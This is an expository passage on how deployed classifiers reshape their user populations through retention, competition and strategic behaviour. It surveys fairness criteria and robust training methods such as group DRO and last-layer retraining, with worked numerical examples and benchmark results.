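To get retention rates from people, Hashimoto and colleagues built systems that suggest the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographics into African American English and Standard American English. They made five training mixes, in which African American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. For each mix, they trained one system with average-loss training and one with DRO.

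The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant copied ten tweets in one of the two dialects by clicking on an on-screen keyboard that showed suggestions from one of the systems. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect, giving 1,000 responses. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers counted a "yes" as staying.

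They then fitted curves to the results for the five mixes to estimate satisfaction and retention at any mix, and ran the retention model with those curves. Replacing average-loss training with DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority group, the people copying African American English, from 3.7 to 4.0, and raised retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly in the other group. With 100 arrivals per period, the minority group's increase in retention would double the size at which a group settles in the model, from 333 users to 667.

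Those numbers are limited evidence about departures, because participants stated an intention to use the suggestions but had no opportunity to stay or leave. All the later changes in group size were simulated. Participants also copied tweets the researchers had assigned, and did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. The satisfaction question was "how happy were you with this hit?", meaning the whole paid task, so the answers may also reflect the clumsy keyboard.

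Surprisingly, the minority group was more satisfied than the majority under DRO. Participants' comments suggested that they cared more about good completions of slang than of common words, but the training loss does not distinguish between the two. If users judge a product by different errors than its developers measure, ν(R) needs a measure of error closer to what users notice.

### Whether people leave after errors

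The best field evidence comes from *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013), which reports a 47-day experiment in early 2011 on 2.2 million users of a commercial search engine. A random half of them got results from an older, worse ranking program. These users were active on 0.3% fewer days than the others (4.500 against 4.515). The average time between a user's first and last active day was about the same in both halves, so there was no sign that more people had left.

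Many users hardly noticed the change, because the top results for common queries often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 5,000 people in each half who made one of the worst-affected queries only after the third week. Among those with the worse ranking, daily search sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% later. But people who had seen many bad results did not search significantly less often than people who had seen one or two, so the data do not support the retention model's assumption that use falls steadily as errors increase.

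The mix of queries also changed. Before these users saw the bad results, about 40% of their queries were navigational, meaning searches for a particular website. That share reached 64% on day 40. Users seem to have kept using the search engine for easy searches and taken the hard ones elsewhere. If we treat easy and hard queries as groups, the ranking program caused a subpopulation shift.

Evidence from the taxi service Uber also points to reduced use. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) compared riders whose trips ran far past the predicted arrival time with similar riders whose trips were on time. The late riders went on to spend 5–10% less. The comparison was matched rather than randomised, its details are unpublished, and three of the four researchers worked at Uber. A slow trip is also annoying whatever the app predicted. In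 a randomised experiment on 1.5 million late riders, a $5 coupon raised later spending slightly while an apology alone did little, so retention depends on more than the error rate.

Using a service less affects the training data in much the same way as leaving it. If half of a group's members leave, or if all of them send half as many messages, the group contributes half as many cases. A team should therefore track cases per user as well as the number of users.

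Neither of these studies compares groups with different error rates. Research on speech recognition and dialect covers a badly served group but gives little evidence of how many people leave. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, finds that speakers of African American English consistently face higher word error rates. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), 215 speakers of under-represented dialects at four US sites described what they do when speech recognition fails. Almost half (49.8%) ticked "I just stop using it", ranging from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where only 25 people took part.

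Liang and Wassink read this answer as giving up the technology completely. But participants could tick several answers, 83% said they repeat themselves, and all reported using voice technology regularly, so some may have meant that they give up on a particular request. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* describes Black older adults who did this, dropping a question that a Google Home speaker had failed to understand and asking it something else. The survey also had no comparison group of people whose speech the technology handles well.

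Other people stay and adapt. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, followed 30 African American users for two weeks, and 28 of them said they had changed how they speak to be understood. The researchers had recruited only people who used voice technology at least a few times a month, which excluded anyone who had already quit. Surveys of current users generally have this problem, which makes departures look rarer than they are.

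Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 speakers of African American Language for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities*. Some people typed their messages instead of dictating them. One had their daughter talk to the family's smart speaker, so the household remained a customer but that person's speech disappeared from the data. A researcher who interviewed Black patients kept using automatic transcription for work and corrected the transcripts by hand.

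### When errors have little effect on the mix

That researcher's case shows why a steady group share does not prove that a group is well served. People who must use a system for work cannot easily leave it, and neither can hospital patients whose scans a program reads. If ν is the same for every group whatever its error rate, the groups' long-run shares match their shares of new arrivals. Groups A and B would then settle at 50% each, even if their error rates stayed at 5% and 20%. People with no alternative may also stay, since a bad service can be better than none.

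Most real services probably lie between that case and ν = 1 − R. Suppose 10% of users leave each month for unrelated reasons, and each percentage point of error drives away a further 0.2% of users. With error rates of 5% and 20%, A settles at 909 users and B at 714, so B's share is 44%. If retraining moves the error rates to 4% and 25%, B's share falls only to 42%, a much smaller drop than in the first example, where it fell from 20% to 14%.

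People also have to notice an error before they can react to it. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) lists medical diagnostic tools among the products that people may abandon because of errors, but a patient will not leave over a missed diagnosis that nobody has discovered.

Users can also react slowly. In the search experiment, sessions per user rose for the first three days as people tried again with new queries, and the cumulative fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. A team that looked only at the first few days would have concluded that users liked the worse program. But slow reactions also give the team time to correct the errors before the mix of users has changed much.

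A company can estimate its own retention function when it releases a new version. It gives the new version to a random half of each group, keeps the other half on the old version, and records errors, cases per user and departures for several weeks. Small groups make this difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in monthly retention from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 1,100 users on each version. Group B has 500 users in all, so the company would have to combine about five months of results.

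## Allowing for fairness rules, competing services and people who adapt

A company that sees a group of users shrinking may adopt a fairness rule, which requires the classifier to treat groups alike on some measure. Some of these rules fail to stop the decline, and some cause it. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Xueru Zhang and colleagues added fairness rules to the retention model and worked out when this happens.

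### Four fairness criteria

The classifier in their model gives each person a score and accepts people who reach a threshold, which can differ between two groups. Each period, the company chooses the thresholds that make the fewest errors on its current users, subject to one of four criteria:

- Same threshold: both groups need the same score.
- Equal opportunity: among people the classifier should reject, it wrongly accepts the same fraction of each group. (Other researchers usually apply the term to people it should accept. The analysis is much the same.)
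- Statistical parity: the classifier accepts the same fraction of each group.
- Equal loss: the classifier has the same error rate on each group.

Under all of these except equal loss, a higher threshold for one group means a higher threshold for the other. If the two groups have different best thresholds, the company has to compromise, and the compromise shifts toward the larger group's best threshold because that group contributes more of the cases.

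Suppose the company uses the same threshold for groups A and B, although the best threshold is 60 for A and 40 for B. Each group has an error rate of 4% at its own best threshold, and a threshold d points away adds d²/16 percentage points. The threshold with the fewest errors overall is then the average of 60 and 40, weighted by the groups' shares. The first users are 60% A and 40% B, and each month 60 people join A and 40 join B. The retention rate is ν = 1 − R.

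| A's share of users | Threshold | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52 | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 70% | 54 | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| 80% | 56 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 89% | 57.9 | 4.3% | 24.0% |

B has the higher error rate from the start, so its members leave faster and its share falls. Retraining then moves the threshold towards 60, which keeps more of A's users and fewer of B's. Newcomers slow the decline but cannot reverse it, because the gap between the two departure rates widens every month. B's share settles at about 11% of users, although B still supplies 40% of the newcomers.

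Zhang and colleagues call the requirement behind this loop the monotonicity condition. It holds if, when a group's share rises, the retrained classifier keeps more of that group's users and fewer of the other's. If the condition holds, both groups are growing at first, and the initial users are split between the groups in the same proportions as newcomers, then a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share in every later period. The researchers prove that the condition holds when both groups have the same threshold, or under equal opportunity or statistical parity, provided that people leave because of errors, the scores within each group keep the same distribution, and the scores of people with different labels are reasonably well separated.

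This does not hold for every service. The company in the last section chose between two fixed versions of its classifier. After a small change in the mix of users, it still chose the same version, so group B could recover from a small loss of users.

According to the paper, a group may also disappear entirely. Steady arrivals prevent this, as in the last section, and B's share then goes to zero only if almost nobody leaves A. But the group can shrink faster than the example suggests. When the researchers trained the classifier on the remaining users instead of giving it the true score distributions, it made more errors on the shrinking group because so few examples of it were left.

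### Matching the rule to the reason people leave

Equal loss would have protected group B in the example. A shared threshold of 50 gives both groups an error rate of 10.25%, so they leave at the same rate and B keeps its 40% share. A company that watches only overall error would reject this threshold, because the lopsided outcome in the last row of the table has a lower overall error rate, about 6.4%. The best solution here is to use separate thresholds, 60 for A and 40 for B, which give both groups an error rate of 4%.

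That works because both groups are equally easy to classify. If the best achievable error rates are 5% for A and 20% for B, equalizing loss means making the classifier worse for A until its error rate for A is also 20%. In the last section's example with those error rates, A would shrink from 2,000 users to 500, the same as B. B's share would rise to 50%, but its members would get the same service as before. A criterion that preserves group shares therefore does not always help the smaller group.

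Equal loss also works only if people leave because of errors. Loan applicants may instead leave because the lender rejected them, whether or not the decision was correct. In that case, statistical parity is the criterion that equalises departures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a criterion sustains the groups' shares only if it equalises whatever drives people away.

When the classifier also affects arrivals, they suggest searching for thresholds at which each group's long-run size is proportional to its natural arrivals. In the simplest version, this means dividing the fraction of would-be newcomers who join by the fraction of users who leave, and making that ratio the same for every group. If 90% of A's would-be newcomers join and 10% of its users leave each month, the ratio is 9. If errors deter some of B's would-be newcomers and only 60% join, B's monthly departure rate must be 6.7%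 to match.

The experiments support the conclusion within the model. With simulated scores and departures driven by errors, equal loss kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals. Under the other three criteria, one group came to dominate, in some runs even when the other had more newcomers, and small changes in arrivals could produce very different final shares. When departures depended on one type of error instead, equal opportunity did better. When people reacted only to the type of error that affects people with their own label, none of the four criteria preserved the shares.

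The researchers also trained classifiers on census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. The records contain no arrivals or departures, so the researchers used their equation to simulate both. The experiment tests whether the loop can arise with realistic scores, but not whether people leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the best definition of fairness for systems that recommend content depends on how users and creators behave, even when a system's goals stay the same.

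### Several services with the same potential users

The retention model doesn't account for the fact that people who leave may go to a competitor, which can then learn from their data. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022, revised 2024), Dean, Curmei and colleagues study groups of users who divide their time among several services. Each group gradually spends more time on the services that make fewer errors on its cases, and each service retrains on the users it has.

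Let s_k be the size of group k, u_kj the fraction of its time it spends on service j, and R_kj that service's risk on the group. The total risk is

Σ_k Σ_j s_k u_kj R_kj

Users lower this total when they move to a service that suits them better, and a service lowers it when it retrains on its current users, so the total never rises. If every service uses the best model for its current users, the total is a concave function of the time fractions (it curves downwards). Its lowest points, which are the stable outcomes, are therefore at the corners, where each group spends all its time on one service. A group can stably divide its time only if each service it uses already has the best possible model for that group, and a tiny change in the risks makes the division unstable.

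The last section's example, with groups at −1 and 1, shows how much this differs from having a single service. There, θ drifted towards the larger group and left the other badly served. Now suppose there are two services and two groups of equal size. The group at 1 spends 51% of its time on the first service, and the group at −1 spends 51% on the second.

1. Retraining moves the first service to θ = 0.02 and the second to θ = −0.02.
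2. The group at 1 now has a loss of 0.96 on the first service and 1.04 on the second.
3. It moves towards the first. If it multiplies its time on each service by e^(−loss) and rescales to 100%, the first service's part rises from 51% to 53%.
4. Repeating these steps takes it to 59%, 74%, 95% and 99.9%.

The group at −1 does the same with the second service. Each service ends up with one group, and the loss of both groups approaches zero. This is the same feedback that ruined the smaller group's experience when there was only one service.

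Not every stable outcome is this good. Suppose there are two services and three groups at 0, 1 and 5, which make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. The total risk is lowest, at 0.225, when the first two groups share a service and the small group has its own. But if one service has the group at 0 and the other has the groups at 1 and 5, no group wants to switch. The small group then has a loss of 10.7 instead of zero, and the total risk is nearly six times as high. Dean and colleagues prove that the gap between a stable outcome and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

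In the researchers' simulations with three equal groups and two services, slightly different starting points led to three different final divisions. With 50 groups, adding services one at a time lowered the total risk, but some groups' risk rose when a new service appeared. The researchers also used California census data to simulate how six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population, would switch among three services that predicted commuting times. Each group ended up with a single service.

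The paper gives examples from real markets. Older people are more common on Facebook and younger people on Snapchat, and different music services dominate in different countries. The researchers do not claim that retraining is the main cause of these patterns, which friends, language and marketing could also explain.

The result assumes that there are at least as many groups as services, which is easy to satisfy because a group can be a single person. It also assumes, among other things, that each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

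The assumption most likely to fail is that people switch services freely. Some people have no alternative, and others never try the alternatives they have. Under the updating rule above, a service that starts with none of a group's time never gains any. If a group always spends 20% of its time on one service out of habit, the total risk still does not rise, but the proof that stable outcomes assign each group to one service no longer applies.

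Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) model such habits in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. A user goes to a favourite service with probability τ, whatever its quality, and otherwise to the service with the lowest loss. The researchers prove that if τ is at least one half, a service can end up with an arbitrarily high loss on the whole population, even though a model that serves everyone well exists. The service fits its model to the people who already prefer it and never gets enough data from the others to learn to serve them.

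This is consistent with the finding that competition helps users, because Dean and colleagues count the errors people meet on the services they use, whereas Narang and colleagues count the errors each service would make on everyone. The second count matters to a company as soon as it enters a new market or a rival closes. In the example, the first service has a loss near zero on its own users but would have a loss of 4 on the others, and this would not be visible in its own data. Narang and colleagues propose adding training examples labelled by competitors' models, which works if those models perform well on the whole population.

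### People who change their inputs or their behaviour

People can also stay with a service and change the classifier's inputs. Penn and Patty (2026) distinguish two kinds of response in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. A loan applicant may improve a score without becoming more likely to repay, which changes the inputs but not the true label. Or the applicant may pay off debts and become a safer borrower, which changes the label as well. Either response can change the distribution within a group, so it goes beyond strict subpopulation shift.

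Groups often differ in how easily their members can adapt to a classifier. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 unqualified people score just below a college's entry mark and 100 qualified people score just above it. Coaching raises scores without improving ability, and 60% of group A can afford it but only 20% of group B. If the unqualified people who can afford coaching get it, the college wrongly admits 60 from A and 20 from B. If it raises the mark to keep them out, qualified people need coaching too, and the college rejects the 40 from A and 80 from B who can't afford it.

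Retraining on such data can add to the problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) cites Xie and Zhang (2024), who found that repeated updates on data from people who adapt could produce lasting disparity even when every update met a fairness criterion.

Most of this research uses models, and few studies have measured how people respond to a particular classifier. The closest examples from earlier sections are the people who changed how they speak to voice technology and the jump in recorded sepsis after US payment rules changed, though the sepsis case involved no machine learning.

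### Abuse that moves to what the classifier misses

The retention model works in reverse for spam, fraud and abusive messages. Ordinary users leave because of the classifier's errors, whereas abusers stop sending the kinds of messages it catches and keep sending the kinds it misses.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of one kind of abusive message and 40% of another. There are 1,000 abusive senders, each sending one message a month, and 900 start with the first kind. Each month, a tenth of the senders whose messages were blocked switch to the other kind. The mix settles when equal numbers switch in each direction, with 296 senders using the first kind and 704 using the second.

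| | At the start | After the mix settles |
|---|---|---|
| Messages blocked | 895 | 563 |
| Messages missed | 105 | 437 |
| Share of abuse caught | 89.5% | 56.3% |

The filter catches each kind as well as it did before. A company that counts only blocked messages would see them fall by more than a third and might conclude that abuse was declining, even though the number of abusive messages reaching users had quadrupled.

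*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a toxic-comment classifier performs when the abuse changes. The classifier was trained on one collection of comments and caught 71% of the toxic comments in another, DynaHate, which earlier researchers had built by having people and models work together to produce hard examples. It caught 85% after an update that concentrated on likely misses, hostile comments about identity groups, likely false alarms and uncertain cases. On later comments from the same source as the training data, the same kind of update raised the figure from 85% to 88%.

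The difference between the two tests suggests that deliberately difficult abuse harms a filter's performance far more than the ordinary passage of time. But the two tests also used comments from different sources, and Xin and colleagues did not observe abusers reacting to a filter in use. Updating the filter does not end the problem. If the updated filter catches 85% of both kinds in the example, senders gain nothing by switching between them, but they can still move to a third kind that the company has not yet labelled.

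### Fairness measures that change after deployment

A classifier can meet a fairness criterion in training and fail it in use even if nobody leaves, switches or adapts. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, attribute this to the decisions people make using the predictions. For example, a hospital treats the patients a model flags as likely to fall ill, and if the treatment works, the predictions look wrong.

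Their example is a model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. In group A, 80% of applicants have high incomes, compared with 60% in group B. Before they start using the model, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of becoming a homeowner without a loan. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises that chance to 81%.

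The model predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners, and it is right for 55% of them in each group. It therefore meets the criterion of equal predictive values, which requires a prediction to be equally reliable for every group. Suppose loan officers see the predictions and, to help group B, approve 90% of its low-income applicants. About 76% of the group's low-income applicants then become homeowners, so the prediction is right for only 24% of them, while it is still right for 55% in group A. The model's overall accuracy for group B falls from 78% to 66%.

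The model now fails the chosen fairness criterion because more people in the poorer group own homes. A successful policy would therefore set off an automatic alarm on this measure. The same kind of change can also violate error-rate criteria. Statistical parity still holds because it depends only on the predictions and the applicants, which have not changed, but it would no longer hold if applicants began to leave or adapt.

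Mishler and Dalmasso recommend criteria based on what would have happened under a fixed baseline decision, such as giving no one a loan. The number of loans granted does not affect those outcomes. Nobody observes them for people who received a loan, so the company has to estimate them from similar people who did not. The estimate is wrong if officers used information missing from the records to decide whom to approve. The approach also assumes that applicants stay the same.

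### When responses make fairness criteria compatible

So far, people's responses have upset fairness criteria. Two papers from 2026 argue that they can also reconcile goals that conflict on fixed data.

The first conflict is between equal error rates and equal predictive values. Let π be the fraction of a group who truly comply with some requirement, TPR the fraction of compliers the classifier accepts and FPR the fraction of non-compliers it accepts. The proportion of accepted people who really comply is

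π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the positive predictive value is 89% in a group where half the people comply and 67% in a group where a fifth do. An imperfect classifier with equal error rates therefore has equal predictive values only if π is the same in both groups. Penn and Patty point out that π can change if people choose whether to comply. A person complies when the cost of doing so is at most r × (TPR − FPR), where r is the reward for acceptance.

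Suppose the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000 and a mean of zero in group A and $1,000 in group B. People with a negative cost would comply even without a reward. With a reward of $1,000 for everyone, 76% of A and 38% of B comply, and the predictive values are 96% for A and 83% for B. If the reward for B rises to about $2,430, 76% of B also complies, and both criteria hold.

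The drawback is that the same decision brings one group a reward almost two and a half times as large. Penn and Patty prove that unequal rewards are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the board, which is how they represent structural disadvantage. Otherwise equal rewards can suffice, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. The argument holds only when people know the rule before they act, so it applies to tax compliance but not to medical diagnosis. An agency would also have to know each group's costs of complying, which are seldom recorded.

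*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) addresses the conflict between fairness and profit. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Lending to someone with a 79% chance loses $5 on average. But if repaying raises that person's chance to 90% next year, and a defaulter gets no second loan, the expected profit next year is about $40. Rejecting the applicant earns nothing in either year. A rule that accepts slightly more people from the disadvantaged group can therefore leave both the lender and the group better off, even though it appeared to reduce profit on the original data.

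Generous lending can harm the people it is meant to help, depending on how loans change their prospects. A loan to an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying loses the lender $100 on average and has a 40% chance of leaving the applicant with a default on record. In tests on credit-score data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that when the lender counted only the results of loans it made, policies with a small weight on fairness did worse for both sides than some fairer policy. When the lender counted classification errors instead, its error rate could fall because applicants had become less creditworthy. People who are very unlikely to repay are easy to classify correctly, so a falling error rate after deployment can mean that the decisions have left some applicants worse off.

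## Training a classifier when the future mix is unknown

When developers don't know what share of future data each group will make up, they can train the classifier to do acceptably on every group, so that its overall error stays tolerable whatever the mix. If they knew the shares, they could weight their training data to match. Their options depend on how many examples are labeled by group.

| Group labels available for | Main options |
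|---|---|
| All training data | Reweighting, group-balanced sampling, group DRO |
| A validation set only | Retraining the last layer on balanced data |
| No data | DRO over nearby distributions, or group DRO on inferred groups |

A validation set is labelled data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model.

### Group labels for all the training data

Reweighting divides each example's weight by the size of its group, so that every group counts equally. The largest group in Waterbirds has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56, so each image in the smallest group gets about 62 times the weight of one in the largest. Group-balanced sampling does the same by drawing equal numbers of examples from each group. In 4,795 draws, the size of the whole training set, each of the 56 rare images comes up about 21 times. A large network can memorise these images,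 so balancing works better with regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

Balancing treats all groups alike, even if one is harder to classify. Group DRO instead gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write its objective as

min over models of max over weights q of Σ q_k R_k

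where the weights q_k add up to one. The usual training procedure has four steps.

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Take a batch of examples and compute each group's average loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

If two groups have losses of 0.3 and 1.2 and s is 0.5, one round moves their weights from 50/50 to 39/61.

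The shared-threshold example from the last section shows how the methods differ. The best threshold is 60 for group A and 40 for group B, and a threshold d points away from a group's best adds d²/16 percentage points to that group's error rate. Now suppose that the lowest possible error rate is 4% for A and 9% for B, and that A makes up 90% of the training data.

| Training method | Threshold | Errors in A | Errors in B | Overall at 90/10 | Overall at 60/40 |
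|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 58 | 4.25% | 29.25% | 6.75% | 14.25% |
| Balancing | 50 | 10.25% | 15.25% | 10.75% | 12.25% |
| Group DRO | 48 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Group DRO stops where any further change would raise one group's error above 13%. It makes nearly twice as many errors on the training mix as average-loss training does, and this loss of accuracy is the most common objection to robust training. The usual reply is that the training mix may not last. In this example, average-loss training makes the fewest errors of the three when B's share is below 30%, balancing when it is between 30% and 55%, and group DRO when it is above 55%.

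A neural network often loses less average accuracy, because it can learn to use different features instead of just moving a threshold. In a comparison by Park and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits from 62.6% to 89.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.4%. Balanced sampling did almost as well, with 87.4% on the worst group and 92.0% on average. Their own method, which also penalises a classifier for relying on differences between backgrounds within one class, reached 91.4% on the worst group and 92.7% on average.

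Small differences between published results mean little. Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, while *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.7% and *ProME* reports 91.4%. The method and dataset are the same, so the gap must come from differences in tuning and test procedure.

### Group labels for a validation set only

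Labelling every training example by group is expensive, and it may be unnecessary. A neural network first turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer then combines these features into a prediction. A network trained on Waterbirds may have learned features for both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. Developers can correct this without retraining the whole network:

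1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on the validation set, with each group's average loss counting equally and a penalty on large weights.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the validation set and testing on the rest.

*ProME* collects published worst-group accuracies for this method and others. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that models sort into toxic and non-toxic.

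| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| *ProME*'s method | Validation | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

Retraining only the last layer on the validation set roughly matches group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, although their validation sets are only a quarter and an eighth the size of their training sets.

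*ProME*'s method splits the training examples into two halves according to how clearly their features match their label. It trains the network to have similar losses on both halves, fits a new last layer to each of several saved versions of the network, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Much of the benefit seems to come from the new last layer. Four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 percentage points on Waterbirds before the last layer was refitted and by 1.25 points afterwards.

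The choice of data for fitting the last layer matters most when a group is small. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with balanced training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was less than two points. *ProME* attributes the difference between the datasets to the number of minority examples. Another likely reason for the gap is that the network has already fitted the training images, so its features are cleaner for them than for new images.

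### No group labels

If nobody knows the groups, a program can still prepare for populations that contain more of the examples the model finds hard. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues minimises the worst average loss over every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. They measure the distance from the training distribution P to another distribution Q by the chi-square divergence,

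D(Q‖P) = the average over P of (Q/P − 1)²

where Q/P is how many times as common an example is in Q as in P. The distributions with a divergence of at most r form a "ball" of radius r around P. The researchers choose

r = (1/α_min − 1)²

where α_min is the smallest group share they want to protect. For α_min = 0.2, the radius is 16. They prove that the worst loss in this ball is at least as high as the loss of any group with a share of 20% or more, so reducing the first puts a ceiling on the second.

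The radius is larger than it needs to be. If a group with a 20% share becomes the whole population, its examples become five times as common and all others disappear. The divergence is then 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4, so a radius of 4 would cover this shift for every group of that size.

Searching through all the distributions in the ball would be impractical, but the worst loss also has a simpler form, called the dual:

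min over η of { C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η }

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero, so only examples with a loss above the threshold η contribute to the average. A loss that exceeds the threshold by 1 adds 100 times as much as one that exceeds it by 0.1. The constant C is √(1 + r) for the divergence as defined here. (Hashimoto and colleagues give √(1 + 2r), which fits a definition with an extra factor of one half.) In practice, developers train the model to minimise the average of (loss − η)₊² for different values of η and keep the best.

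Suppose 80% of examples have a loss of 0.2 and the other 20%, which form one group, have a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.36, but the worst distribution in the ball contains only the group's examples, so the robust loss is 1. Reducing the robust loss therefore requires better results for that group, even though no one has identified it.

This also gives a condition for stopping a group from shrinking below α_min when its members leave because of errors. An earlier section gave a ceiling on the group's risk, which the company cannot measure without group labels. It can measure the robust loss R_dro instead, and the group's share stays above α_min if

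R_dro ≤ ν⁻¹(1 − (1 − ν_max) × b_k / (α_min × Σ b))

where Σ b is the total number of new arrivals and ν⁻¹ converts a retention rate into the risk that produces it. The earlier assumptions still apply, and the group's share of arrivals must also exceed the floor.

The condition is very demanding. In the earlier example, which had a floor of 20%, the right-hand side is 10%. If the loss is the error rate and the radius is 16, the classifier's overall error rate must be below about 0.06% to meet the condition. Once that rate exceeds 6%, the ball includes a population made up entirely of cases the classifier gets wrong, and the robust loss is 100%. But a group can be safe even if the classifier doesn't meet the condition. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation with two clusters, a DRO model still classified 75% of the minority correctly when it had fallen to 1% of the data. Their autocomplete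 experiment also favoured DRO.

A more serious problem is that mislabelled examples also have high losses. In the example above, suppose that 1% of the data, taken from the majority, is mislabelled and has a loss of 5. With a radius of 16, the worst distribution gives 39% of its weight to these errors and 61% to the group. A spammer, for example, can exploit this by repeatedly reporting spam as legitimate mail. The false reports look like a minority that the classifier serves badly, so robust training gives them extra weight.

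Reducing the radius to 4 cuts the errors' weight to 17%, and staff can manually check the examples with the highest losses. Group labels help more, because group DRO averages losses within each group before comparing groups, so scattered errors have little influence. Hashimoto and colleagues do not settle whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They also advise against using their method for loan or admissions decisions, because the examples it gives more weight may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

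### The benchmark of 2023

*Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these methods. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. They tuned every algorithm the same way, trying 16 random settings and running the best one three times. Their main results are for the hardest case, in which developers have no group labels, so methods that need groups, such as group DRO, used class labels instead.

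Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for average-loss training, 64.5% for group DRO, 64.3% for balanced sampling and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Minimising the average loss over only the highest-loss fraction of examples, a method related to chi-square DRO, did worse than average-loss training, at 57.8%.

The researchers balanced the training of the features and the last layer separately, and compared worst-group accuracy with that of average-loss training. The gains depended on the type of shift.

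| Main type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

A new last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. This is often enough if the model has been relying on a misleading background, but not if it has seen too few examples of some group to learn the features that matter for that group. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with strong class imbalance, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On Living17, where the test set contains kinds of animal that were absent from training, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.3%. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy,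 so learning better features may help in cases where balancing the data cannot.

Developers without group labels also need a way to choose between models. Yang and colleagues recommend computing each model's validation accuracy on every class and choosing the model whose lowest class accuracy is highest. On six datasets, this worst-class rule gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice. Choosing by overall accuracy gave an average shortfall of 15.0 points, and 30.9 on CheXpert. The worst-class rule was less reliable on CelebA, where the shortfall was 5.0 points. The hardest group there, blond men, is a small part of its class, so the class accuracy can be high even when the model misclassifies many of them.

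Raising worst-group accuracy can reduce precision as well as average accuracy. Precision is the fraction of cases given a certain label that really have it. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision across the trained models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 38 healthy people, so its precision is 44%. A balanced version finds 42, which raises accuracy on the ill from 60% to 84%, but it wrongly flags 152 healthy people, so its precision is only 22%. That may be acceptable for a screening test, but it may not be for a program that blocks bank accounts.

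Some results have improved since 2023. On CivilComments, which Yang and colleagues list under attribute imbalance and class imbalance, *ProME* reaches 78.7%, well above the roughly 70% of group DRO and last-layer retraining. However, this is only one dataset, and the figures come from different test procedures. Groups absent from the training data remain a problem for all these methods.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

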